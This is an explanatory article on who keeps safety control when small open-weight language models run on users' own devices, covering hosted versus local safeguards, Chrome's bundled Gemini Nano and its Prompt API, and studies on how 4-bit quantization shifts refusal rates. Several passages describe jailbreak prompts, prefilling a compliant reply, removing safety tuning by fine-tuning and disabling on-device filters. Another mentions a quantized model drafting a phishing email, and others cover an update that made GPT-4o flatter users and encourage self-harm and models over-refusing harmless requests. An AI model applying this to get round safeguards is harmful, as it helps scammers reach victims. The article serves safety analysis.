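# Who is responsible for safety when small open AI models run locally

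## What changes when a model runs on the user's own device

Small language models have fewer than about four billion parameters and can run on a phone or an ordinary laptop. Most people know language models as hosted services. They type a request into a website or an app, and a company's servers compute the answer. The company can inspect, block or record both. Developers publish small models as files, which code editors, browsers and phone apps now run on the user's own hardware. A model that runs this way is called a local model, and its requests and answers need not reach any company. It works offline, keeps private data on the device and has no per-request fee. It also lacks most of the safeguards that companies have built around their hosted models, and control over the remaining safeguards is divided among half a dozen parties.

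### What the file contains

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. Its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers. During training, software runs the model on huge amounts of text and makes small changes to these numbers to improve the predictions. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and a program to run them has a working copy of the model.

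An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that label is usually wrong, because most developers keep the training code and data private. Some also restrict use through the licence, as Meta does with its Llama models.

After its main training run, a model will continue a request for a bomb recipe as readily as a request for a cake recipe. Safety tuning is further training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, so there is no separate safety component that a developer could lock.

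Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at legal drafting or at a language with few speakers. Safety tuning is a form of fine-tuning, which is why later fine-tuning can weaken it. Fine-tuning can be inexpensive, because a person can leave the original parameters fixed and train only a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

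Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store, going from 32 or 16 bits down to as few as 3 (Sokhansanj, 2025, *Local AI Governance*). The model then takes less memory and runs faster, but loses some quality. Researchers have had to measure whether the rounding also weakens safety tuning.

Quantization explains much of why small models fit on ordinary devices. Eight bits make a byte, so for a model with three billion parameters:

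- at 16 bits each, 3 billion × 16 = 48 billion bits, or 6 GB;
- at 4 bits each, 3 billion × 4 = 12 billion bits, or 1.5 GB.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that running a model takes around 20% more memory than the weights alone. That brings the totals to roughly 7.2 GB and 1.8 GB, and long inputs add more. The larger total would fill nearly all the memory of an 8 GB laptop, while the smaller would leave room for other programs even on many phones. The paper also estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least 810 GB at 16 bits, which means eleven data-centre graphics processors at about $25,000 each. Even at 4 bits it would need some 200 GB, so few people can run it at home, although anyone may download it.

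### One request through a hosted service

Suppose someone asks for an email that poses as a bank's fraud department and persuades customers to type in their passwords.

To use a hosted service, a person first needs an account, which the company can refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocks fraudulent sign-ups, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). An input filter then checks the request. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a model set up to detect one kind of violation. If a classifier suspects spam or malware, the system can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the model from answering.

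Safety tuning takes effect only at this stage, and it may lead the model to decline. If the model writes the email anyway, an output filter can still catch the text before the user sees it.

The exchange also leaves a record. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for API customers for up to 30 days, and these may include the prompt, the response and the classifier results. Such records help identify abuse because someone might want one fake bank email for a staff training course, but would be very unlikely to need four hundred in an afternoon. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and checks the summaries for abuse that is visible only across many of them.

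A company that finds abuse can act on the account. Under its usage policy, Anthropic may warn users or slow, suspend or end their access. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The total includes people who broke other rules, such as the one on supported regions, so it is a better measure of how many accounts the company can act on than of how much harm it prevents.

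The last safeguard is the host's power to change a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to show that the host of a closed model can replace a harmful version for all its users, which the publisher of an open model cannot do. A host can also withdraw a model altogether. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and the company disabled both for every customer, as reported in CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). People who prefer local models see this power as a reason to leave hosted services, since a provider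 can use it for commercial or political reasons as easily as for safety.

Figures that OpenAI published in July 2026 for its GPT-5.6 models give a rough idea of how much the outer layers add to safety tuning. OpenAI tested the models' own responses to severe biology prompts, without its monitoring systems. The strongest of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided an unsafe response in 94.3% of cases. Some of the prompts came from people trying to break the model, so the remaining 5.7% is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use, but it shows why OpenAI treats safety training as one layer among several. The company worries less about a single bad answer than about persistent attempts. It expects that anyone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, and that frequent refusals and bans would slow them down.

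Hosting does not guarantee all of these steps. OpenAI lets approved business customers keep their content out of the abuse logs, and those customers then become responsible for ensuring their own users follow OpenAI's policies, even though the model still runs on OpenAI's servers.

### The same request on the user's device

Now the person types the same words into a program that runs a small open-weight model on a laptop.

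| Step | Hosted service | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The company can refuse or close it | Gone: anyone with the file can run it |
| Input filter | The company screens the request | Gone, unless the product builder added one |
| Model | Safety tuning may lead it to decline | Remains, but the user can alter the weights |
| Output filter | The company screens the answer | Gone, unless the product builder added one |
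| Log | The company keeps a record | Gone: any record stays on the device by default |
| Suspension | The company can cut off an abuser | Gone: there is no access to cut off |
| Later correction | The company changes the model for everyone | Gone: a new version reaches only those who install it |

Only the model's safety tuning and any safeguards the product builder added around it can still stop the fake bank email. If the model declines, the person can keep rephrasing the request and no one counts the attempts, so the friction that OpenAI relies on is absent.

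The product builder puts a model into a tool, app or device and supplies it to others. It can restore some of the missing safeguards, for instance by adding a guard model, a separate and usually small model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that in some contexts developers will have to add safeguards to match the protections of OpenAI's hosted products. But the user controls any filter that runs on their machine, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

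Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. A child with a homework app, for example, will probably never look for the setting. For these users, a filter on the device can work about as well as one on a server. Neither the filter nor the model's safety tuning offers much protection against a determined attacker. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI reported in August 2026 that they had defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

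Without a central log, harm is also harder to detect when no attacker is involved. If a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, a hosting company might find the pattern in its traffic and correct it, but the developer of a local model learns of the problem only if someone reports it. Yet a central log would remove a main reason to run a model locally, which is that no outsider keeps a record. Sokhansanj gives the examples of medical researchers, who have used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports, and lawyers, who risk exposing confidential material when a cloud service records their prompts.

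These safeguards are lost when the person making the request also controls the machine, not simply because the model's weights are open. A company can run an open-weight model on its own servers with accounts, filters and logs like those of any closed model.

### The chain of actors

A model often passes through several hands between its training and the laptop. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model with open weights. Another company, Unsloth, then published quantized versions that run on high-end consumer hardware. A person who uses one of those files depends on both companies and probably on others besides. The full chain has seven kinds of actor, and each can still change something once the weights are public:

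- The model developer, which trained the model and released its weights, can publish a corrected version or a warning.
- The converter, which quantizes or repackages the weights and publishes the resulting file, can replace that file with a better one.
- The repository, a website such as Hugging Face that stores models for download, can remove a file or attach a notice to it.
- The maker of the software that runs the model can change default settings and fix security flaws in its next release.
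- The product builder can send out an update with a different model, a stricter filter or new standing instructions.
- The deploying organisation, such as a hospital that installs the product for its staff, can restrict who uses it and for what, keep its own logs, or withdraw it.
- The user can change anything on a machine that he or she controls, including the weights, and can decline every update.

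One company may fill several of these roles, and some roles may go unfilled, so two people running nearly identical weights can have very different protection. A phone maker that trains its own model and builds it into its own operating system is the developer, converter and product builder, and can correct a fault with an ordinary system update. A hobbyist who downloads a converter's file and opens it in a free program has no product builder, so no one has chosen a filter for them.

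Casper and colleagues point out that longer chains of modification and redistribution, often across several countries, give a single party more opportunity to introduce harmful behaviour and make it harder for investigators to work out who did. A converter's file may have the developer's name in its title even though the developer never tested the file. Legal accountability is a separate matter, and the EU AI Act sorts these parties into its own legal roles.

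### Why no one can recall released weights

Everything on that list applies only to future copies or to copies that someone chooses to update. Nobody on it, apart from the user, can reach a file already on the user's disk. The weights are ordinary data that people can copy as easily as a film, and they run without permission from the developer's servers.

Removing a model from Hugging Face still has some effect, because many casual users will not find another copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. More determined users can look for a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere, and there are many copies of popular models. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, more than three million times a month.

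Correcting a flaw is harder than withdrawing a file, because everyone in the supply chain has to adopt the correction. Suppose a developer discovers that its small model gives harmful answers to people in distress, and publishes new weights. Each converter must quantize the new weights, each product builder must test and ship the new file, and each user must accept the update. If any of them does nothing, the old version stays in use there. The developer cannot warn everyone who runs the model, because it has no list of them.

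Because a release cannot be undone, more of a developer's safety work has to happen beforehand. OpenAI expected attackers to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b after release, so it first fine-tuned a copy itself to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks. The copy did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability in either area, and the company released the model. Developers can also release a model in stages, giving access to progressively larger groups before publishing the weights.

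Such tests are less suited to small models because they look for catastrophic capabilities, which a model with three billion parameters is less likely to have than one forty times its size. A small model can still write the fake bank email or give bad advice to someone in distress. The tests are not conclusive for large models either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers do not yet know how to rigorously estimate the worst a model might do once people tamper with it.

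## How small models reach developer tools, browsers and phones

A small model can reach a device inside a product, as part of the browser or operating system, or as a download the user chose. The route determines who can still replace or remove the model, and often whether the user knows it is there.

### Models bundled with a product

Since 2024, JetBrains, which makes code editors, has shipped small models that suggest the rest of a line as a programmer types. These suggestions must appear within a fraction of a second, many times a minute, which is easier without waiting for a server to respond. Running the model locally also keeps an employer's unpublished code on the employer's machines.

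The product builder picks the model and can test it on the one job it will do. Most programmers never learn the model's name, because they see only its suggestions in grey text. New versions come with the editor's ordinary updates, so the builder can fix a fault for everyone who installs them. Programmers who dislike the feature can usually turn it off in the settings. The builder also decides what to log, so an editor might keep no record or might report how often programmers accept a suggestion. Even when the model runs locally, the rest of the program can still send data elsewhere.

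Some code editors let the programmer choose the model. Google's *Gemma 4*, the announcement of a family of open-weight models, suggests using them for Agent Mode in Android Studio, Google's editor for Android apps. If an editor accepts any local model, a bad suggestion may come from a model that the editor's maker never tested.

### Models supplied by the browser or operating system

If ten apps each bundled a 4 GB model, the models would take up 40 GB. A browser or phone maker can instead install one model and let other developers' software use it. The app's developer then writes the model's instructions, while the browser or phone maker chooses the model.

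Google supplies Gemini Nano, its small model for Chrome and Android phones, as a component of its own products and does not release the weights for others to run or adapt. Google also controls updates, so it can replace or delete copies already on users' devices, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

That power comes from the update channel, and a company can have it over an open-weight model too. Microsoft's Edge browser runs Phi-4-mini, according to Web Highlights, an extension that summarises pages using the browser's own model. Anyone can also download Phi-4-mini separately, and Microsoft cannot update those copies.

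### The 4 GB file in Chrome

Google has offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, but many users first heard of it in May 2026, when they found a file of about 4 GB called weights.bin on their disks. Complaints spread from That Privacy Guy's blog post *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*.

The blogger had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for an automated audit of websites. Software loaded the pages without any human input. Six days later the profile contained Gemini Nano. The Mac's log of file changes showed that Chrome had created the model's folder on 24 April and moved the finished file into place about 14 minutes later. Chrome had also installed several smaller models, which the blogger identifies as text-safety and prompt-routing models, so Gemini Nano seems to come with some filtering that a download of the model alone would lack.

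Google's documentation for developers describes how a profile could get the model without the user clicking anything. Normally, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the download starts when a website or extension first tries to open a session with the model. Chrome then tests the graphics processor and chooses a variant with about four billion parameters or one with about two billion. Weaker machines may run the model on the main processor or get no model at all. But on a new profile, if Chrome's scam detection, which uses Gemini Nano, is active, a website can start the download just by checking whether the model is available. The blogger instead attributes the download to a background-download feature that Google was rolling out, but in both explanations Chrome downloaded the model without asking the user.

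Google replied that the model powers security features without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when a device runs low on resources. The company had begun rolling out an off switch in February, but 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) reported finding it on a Windows machine and not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users’ devices?* rated the complaint "mostly true", noting that the download did not affect every computer and that users could remove the model through a setting.

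By August Google had revised its help page to say that Chrome downloads the models only if the device has about 20 GB of free space, an unmetered connection and "sufficient" performance (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*). Google confirmed that the installed models still took up about 4 GB. *Chrome may use an extra 20 gigabytes of storage on your devices* (Brinkmann, 2026) described the 20 GB figure as a large increase in the storage requirement. But Google (2025) had already listed 22 GB in its instructions for developers, so the revision seems mainly to have given ordinary users information that was already available to developers.

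Users can turn off Chrome's local models with the "On-device AI" switch, under "System" in the browser's settings. This deletes the models and prevents Chrome from installing them again. Deleting the file by hand may not remove the model for good, because the next website or extension that opens a session can start a new download. Employers can block the model on all their machines through an enterprise policy.

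Brink's *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome* lists scam warnings among the features that may use Chrome's local models, along with writing help, page summaries and tab organisation. A user who turns the models off to free disk space may therefore lose some protection against fraud.

Chrome's settings page once said that the models ran on the device "without sending your data to Google servers", but That Privacy Guy later reported that Google had removed those words. The "AI Mode" button in the address bar, Chrome's most visible AI feature, sends queries to Google's servers and does not use Gemini Nano, but someone who has heard about the local model could easily assume that those queries stay on the laptop.

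### Whether any website can call the model

The security company TrendAI described a different problem in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*. It reported that once the 4.27 GB model is on a machine, any HTTPS website can run it with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. Almost every website now uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection.

Websites reach Gemini Nano through the Prompt API, which lets a page's code send the model a request and receive its answer. Browser extensions have had access since Chrome 138 and ordinary websites since Chrome 148. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025, updated May 2026) says that the site a person is visiting has access by default. Content embedded from another site, such as an advertisement, needs permission, which the owner of the site being visited grants without involving the visitor.

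The draft technical standard, Web Machine Learning's *Prompt API*, likewise requires an encrypted connection and lets websites control access by embedded content. Neither document describes a consent prompt. Google's page gives a maximum length for each session but no limit on how many sessions or requests a site may start. That omission is weaker evidence than a test would be, but Voss, in *The Browser That Brought Its Own AI*, also reports no rate limit.

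MDN's *Prompt API*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, appears to contradict TrendAI. It says that a page can open a session only if the user has recently interacted with it, for instance by clicking. Searchfox's *Writer Create User Activation* contains an automated test for the Writer API, a related set of commands for generating text. But that test checks that a page needs a user interaction only if the browser has yet to download the model, and not once the model is ready. The draft standard says that the two APIs share their underlying machinery, so the Prompt API probably behaves the same way. If so, TrendAI is right about machines that already have the model. Even when Chrome requires a click, the visitor may click on a menu without knowing that this will start an AI model.

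Calling the model does not let a website read the visitor's files. In *Intent to Prototype*, the notice that proposed opening the API to websites, Denicola (2025) says the model is not trained on local user data and has no access to it. The site can still use the visitor's processor and battery for its own purposes. It can also learn from the availability check whether the visitor has a fairly powerful computer. Voss points out that this is one more clue for tracking people across the web.

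Local processing also does not keep anything private from the site itself. The page supplies the request and receives the answer as ordinary text, which it can send to its own server. A fraudulent site could use visitors' computers to write fake bank emails. No AI company would see those requests, and the visitors would see no sign that their computers were being used this way.

Chrome does ask before a site uses the camera, microphone or location. *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, makes a general argument for asking less often because people become overloaded as more sites ask for permission. That is a reasonable objection to another pop-up, but it does not explain the lack of a usage indicator, which would interrupt no one. *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Opera's WebAI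 preview, which also lets websites use local models, has site-specific permissions. According to MDN, two browser vendors oppose the Prompt API altogether.

### Rules for apps that call a built-in model

A developer who builds on Gemini Nano gives up control over which model answers. *Chrome and model setup*, a guide for site owners using an extension to the website management system TYPO3, states that the browser and device control the model's availability. Two visitors to the same page may get model variants of different sizes.

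The model can also change between visits. Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, downloads it in the background and switches over without a pause. A website's code cannot detect which version is installed, so a homework site could test its instructions on Monday and have them run on a different version on Friday. But if Google finds that Gemini Nano gives dangerous advice, it can correct most copies within days, almost as quickly as the host of a server model could.

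In 2025, Google told developers at the top of its Prompt API instructions to acknowledge its Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy, which bans phishing among other things, before using the API. The May 2026 version of the instructions no longer contains that line. The policy may still apply through other terms, but a developer who follows the current page could start using the API without learning about the policy.

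Google would find it difficult to enforce the rules on websites. While the feature was on trial, a website needed a token from Google, which Google could withdraw. Now a site can call the model without a token, and the requests do not pass through Google's servers. Google has more control over extensions, because it runs the store that distributes them and can remove any that break the rules.

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* sets more demanding standards for Chrome's own features. It calls for obvious signs that a feature is using model output and a chance for people to review text before it goes to a third party, and recommends filtering the output where possible. A website that uses the same model can present a chatbot's answers to visitors as if a member of staff had written them.

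Apple opened the model behind Apple Intelligence, its set of built-in AI features, to other companies' apps in 2025. Developers who use it must follow Apple's acceptable-use requirements, and the software that connects apps to the model also screens requests and answers. Apple reviews apps before they enter its App Store and can remove them later, a means of enforcement that Google lacks over websites. Users can turn Apple Intelligence off, which frees about 7 GB on a Mac, according to Cuevas's *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model*.

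### Models the user downloads

Ollama and LM Studio are programs for people who want to choose a model themselves. Users control Ollama mainly by typing commands. Octomind, a vendor of software for AI agents, describes one command to install Ollama, another to download a model, and a third to remove the model. LM Studio does much the same through a window with a search box and a chat panel.

These users know that they have installed a language model, and which one, but they may not learn much else about it unless they read its documentation. Any chat history stays on their disk unless they connect the program to something that sends it elsewhere. The model also stays the same until they replace it. This helps researchers repeat experiments, but a user who has lost interest in updates can run a faulty version for years.

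Ollama also makes the model available to other programs on the same computer, through a local address. A user might download a model for private chats and later install a note-taking app that also uses it. The user chose the model, but the app's developer wrote many of its instructions. If the app gives bad medical advice, the app's developer can say the user picked an unsuitable model, and the model's developer can say it never saw the instructions.

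Google designed Gemma 4 E2B, an open-weight model, to run offline on phones and on very small computers such as the Raspberry Pi. Developers can also use it to prototype Android apps that may later run on Gemini Nano 4, a closed model. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than the terms for earlier Gemma models.

The "E" in E2B stands for "effective". Google DeepMind, which developed the model, says it has 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion in total. Most of the difference is in lookup tables. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. E2B has an extra table of these lists for each of its 35 layers, the successive stages of its computation. With a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, the extra tables hold more than nine million lists. The model needs only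 a few of them at a time, so the tables take up storage but require very little computing.

The two counts therefore answer different practical questions. At 4 bits per parameter:

- all 5.1 billion parameters take up about 2.55 GB, which is roughly the size of the file;
- the 2.3 billion effective parameters take up about 1.15 GB, which is roughly what must stay in working memory if the program leaves the tables in storage.

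E2B is small by its effective parameter count, but its total count is slightly above the four-billion cutoff. Any rule with a parameter threshold would have to specify which count applies.

Small models are no longer necessarily very limited. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Gemma 4 E2B scored 44.0%, against 29.1% for Gemma 3 27B, a previous-generation model with more than five times as many total parameters. Part of that gain may come from the step-by-step reasoning that Gemma 4 models can do before answering, since the older model's scores did not involve it. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, E2B still scored lower than the older model, at 60.0% against 67.6%.

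Google DeepMind also tested the Gemma 4 models for harmful content without safety filters, which is how many local users will run them. It reports "minimal policy violations" at every size but gives no rates. The tests covered the models as released, but many people run altered versions. By the time Gemma 4 launched, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma models, and a user searching for a file that fits an old laptop may well pick one.

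### Who keeps control on each route

Someone trying to get a harmful model corrected would have to approach a different party depending on how it reached the device.

| Point of control | Bundled in a product | Supplied by the browser or operating system | Downloaded by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The product builder chooses | The browser or phone maker chooses, sometimes by hardware | The user chooses |
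| Instructions | The product builder writes most of them | The app or website writes them | The user writes them, or a connected app does |
| Updates | The product builder sends them with the product | The browser or phone maker sends them, often automatically | The user has to download a new file |
| Switching off | The user changes a setting, or the builder removes the feature | The user or an employer changes a setting, or the maker removes the model | The user deletes the file |
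| Rules for use | The builder sets terms, within the model's licence | The maker sets terms for developers, with more leverage over store apps than over websites | The model's licence applies |
| Record of requests | The builder decides what the product keeps or sends | The maker need not receive requests, but the app or website can keep its own record | Any record stays on the device unless a connected app sends it elsewhere |
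| What the user is told | Often only the name of the feature | A settings page mentions the model, but Chrome gives no notice when a website calls it | The user sees the model's name and can read its documentation |

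## How quantization affects safety behaviour

Developers usually test a small model before anyone quantizes it, but phones and laptops usually run 4-bit copies, often made by a converter. To check whether a copy is as safe as the original, researchers send both the same harmful requests and compare how often each refuses. They have found that some copies refuse more often than the original and others less often, and that the number of bits alone does not predict which will happen.

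### How often unaltered small models decline

In *Could Mobile AI be Exploited?*, Nakka, Dani and Saxena (2024) gave three small models the 939 questions of Do-Not-Answer, a test set of requests that a responsible model should decline. GPT-4 sorted the replies into six categories, of which only direct compliance counted as harmful. At full precision on a server, Microsoft's Phi-2 gave harmful answers to 230 questions (24%), Google's Gemma-2B to 60 (6%) and Together AI's RedPajama-3B to 10 (1%).

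RedPajama's low figure may not reflect good safety tuning. On the server, it also almost never agreed with a stereotype and never leaked personal data, even when the prompt included examples of such leaks. A model that mostly produced unusable text would get the same results, because one of GPT-4's harmless categories covers replies without a concrete answer.

Newer small models are better at refusing plain harmful requests. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) sent 562 such requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B and to Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, was 1.6%, 0.4% and 6.4% respectively. Any of these models would probably decline if asked outright for the fake bank email.

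Models are much more likely to comply with a harmful request when it is reworded. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around safety tuning, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. On 200 jailbreak prompts that people had used in practice or that were similar to those, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 49%, Llama-3.2-3B with 45% and Qwen3-4B with 24%. Some of these prompts asked for fairly mild things, so the figures overstate how often the models did something dangerous. The same models also refused 17% to 26% of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process.

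### How the rounding works

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so a 4-bit file cannot store most weights exactly. The simplest method divides the weights into small groups and chooses a scale, s, for each group. It then divides each weight w by s and stores the nearest whole number. To use the weight, the program multiplies that number by s again:

stored number = round(w / s)

recovered weight = s × stored number

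Suppose a group has four weights and the format allows whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight is 0.70, so s = 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

| Original weight | w / s | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The error is at most half of s, or 0.05 in this example. With 8 bits, the whole numbers can range from −127 to 127, so s falls to about 0.0055 and the maximum error becomes about 18 times smaller.

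One large weight can make the other weights in its group less accurate. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, s would rise to 1.0, and the four weights above would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Smaller groups limit this error, but every group needs its own scale, which takes up space. Many formats also store an offset for each group, so that the available values don't have to centre on zero. Kaya's standard 4-bit files had groups of 64 weights and used 4.5 bits per weight, including the scales and offsets. Files with groups of 32 used 5.0 bits per weight.

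### Weights, activations and calibration

Engineers describe quantization schemes with labels such as W4A16, which means 4 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each activation, an intermediate value the model computes while processing a request. W4A16 shrinks only the weights, as files for laptops and phones usually do. W4A8 also rounds the activations to 8 bits, and W4A4 rounds both to 4 bits. Rounding the activations can speed up the arithmetic on suitable chips, but it is riskier because a few activations are far larger than the rest and stretch the scale, as the weight of 7.0 did.

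Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that simple rounding at W4A4 raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.2 to 118. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of text, so lower is better. Methods that first reshape the weights and activations so that they round more evenly kept perplexity below 10.

Many methods use calibration data, a small sample of text that the converter runs through the model while quantizing it. GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, use the sample to choose stored numbers that keep the quantized model's calculations close to the original's on that text. Wee and colleagues followed common practice in using 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Encyclopedia articles contain very few refusals, so calibrating on them gives the method little information about which weights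 matter for declining a request.

### Why accuracy can survive when refusals change

Perplexity averages over thousands of words, and accuracy over many test questions. A refusal can depend on just a few words because, according to earlier research that Kaya draws on, safety tuning mainly affects how a reply begins. Suppose the original model gives a 52% probability to an opening that leads to a refusal and 48% to one that starts the fake bank email. If the program always picks the more likely opening, a shift of three percentage points is enough to produce the email, but the effect on average perplexity would be tiny. A similar shift in the other direction could turn an answer into a refusal, which is why quantization can also make a model more cautious.

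A model's safety behaviour can change even when its perplexity barely does. When Kaya added half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity on ordinary replies rose by about 0.5%, which a routine check would probably miss, but the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. Conversely, the 4-bit format MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% without making the model significantly more likely to answer plain harmful requests.

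Wee and colleagues argue that the usual methods aim at the wrong target, because they try to reproduce the original model's outputs in general and have no special reason to preserve its safety tuning. The alternative they propose, contrastive alignment quantization, uses two reference models: the tuned model and the version from before tuning. It adjusts the reshaping step to minimize

D(tuned, quantized) − 0.75 × D(untuned, quantized)

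where D measures how far apart two models' predicted probabilities are. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the tuned one, and the second pushes it away from the untuned one. The second term considers only the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000. Without that restriction, strong versions of the push made the model useless.

They scored the results on SafetyBench, a test of whether a model picks the right answers to questions about safety. At W4A4:

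| Model | Original | Best earlier method | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The gain is clear only for Llama 3.1, and part of it may be luck, because that model's score fell to 58.1% when Wee and colleagues lowered the weight on the second term from 0.75 to 0.5. A model can also choose the safe answer to a test question and still comply with a harmful request, although the contrastive method also gave Qwen2-7B the best resistance to harmful requests. Wee and colleagues did not test models under seven billion parameters or schemes that quantize only the weights, so the method's benefit for the files most local users run is still unknown. The method also requires the untuned model, so people who convert models can use it only if the developer has released that version.

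### What happens to models under about four billion parameters

Nakka and colleagues also ran 4-bit versions of their three models on a OnePlus 12 phone. Harmful answers rose from 60 to 88 for Gemma-2B, from 230 to 302 for Phi-2 and from 10 to 268 for RedPajama-3B. The researchers attribute the increase to quantization, but the phone also ran different software from the server. Because the phone could not hold the 16-bit or 8-bit versions, the experiment cannot separate the effect of quantization from that of the software. RedPajama's increase is the largest but also the hardest to trust, because the model behaved oddly on the server.

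Kaya avoided this problem by running the original and the 4-bit copy in the same software, with the same prompts. The study tested both on plain harmful requests and on 400 jailbreak prompts not used in earlier tests. In a third test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, which shows how easily it can be made to comply instead of refusing. This would be pointless as an attack on a local model, since an attacker could simply remove the safety training by fine-tuning.

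| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts | Compliant reply already begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.7 | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −2.0 | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | +3.8 | −1.6 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the attack success rate, so a plus sign means the 4-bit copy complied more often. Only three changes are large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence: Qwen2.5-3B's increases on plain requests and on prompts that included the start of a reply, and Llama-3.2-3B's decrease on jailbreak prompts. The original Qwen2.5-3B answered 9 of the 562 plain requests, and its 4-bit copy answered 24.

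Llama-3.2-3B's apparent improvement, a fall from 45.0% to 34.8%, came with more refusals of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The 4-bit copy refused 15.2% of them, against 9.5% for the original. It seems to have become more sensitive to the style without getting better at recognising harm. Someone using it to write a crime story might find it more annoying than the original and no safer in practice.

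Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. For each of the two models that had changed, Kaya made three copies with the rounding errors shuffled and three with random noise in their place. On average, these copies behaved almost like the original. When Kaya reversed the sign of every rounding error, the estimated effect also reversed, although neither reversed result was conclusive on its own. The change in refusals therefore seems to depend on the particular pattern of errors. Since different quantization programs produce different patterns, two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

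### Refusals lost and refusals gained

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, concluding in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". In one example, nearly identical to the fake bank email, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B declined to draft a phishing message to a bank's customers, but the 4-bit copy wrote one.

The paper tested six other models, three of them under four billion parameters, on 100 harmful prompts and counted the prompts that the original refused and the 4-bit copy did not. Phi-3.5-mini lost 10 refusals, Llama-3.2-1B lost 5 and Gemma-2-2B lost 4. The paper also gives the total number of prompts on which each model's behaviour changed, and subtracting the lost refusals from that total gives the number of refusals the 4-bit copy gained.

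| Model | Prompts that changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |

By this measure, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B refused more often than the original. The requests it no longer refused still matter to a product builder who has tested a specific request and expects the shipped copy to decline it. But they are weak evidence of a general loss of safety, because individual answers change very easily. In Kaya's tests where the reply had already been started, even 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate stayed about the same.

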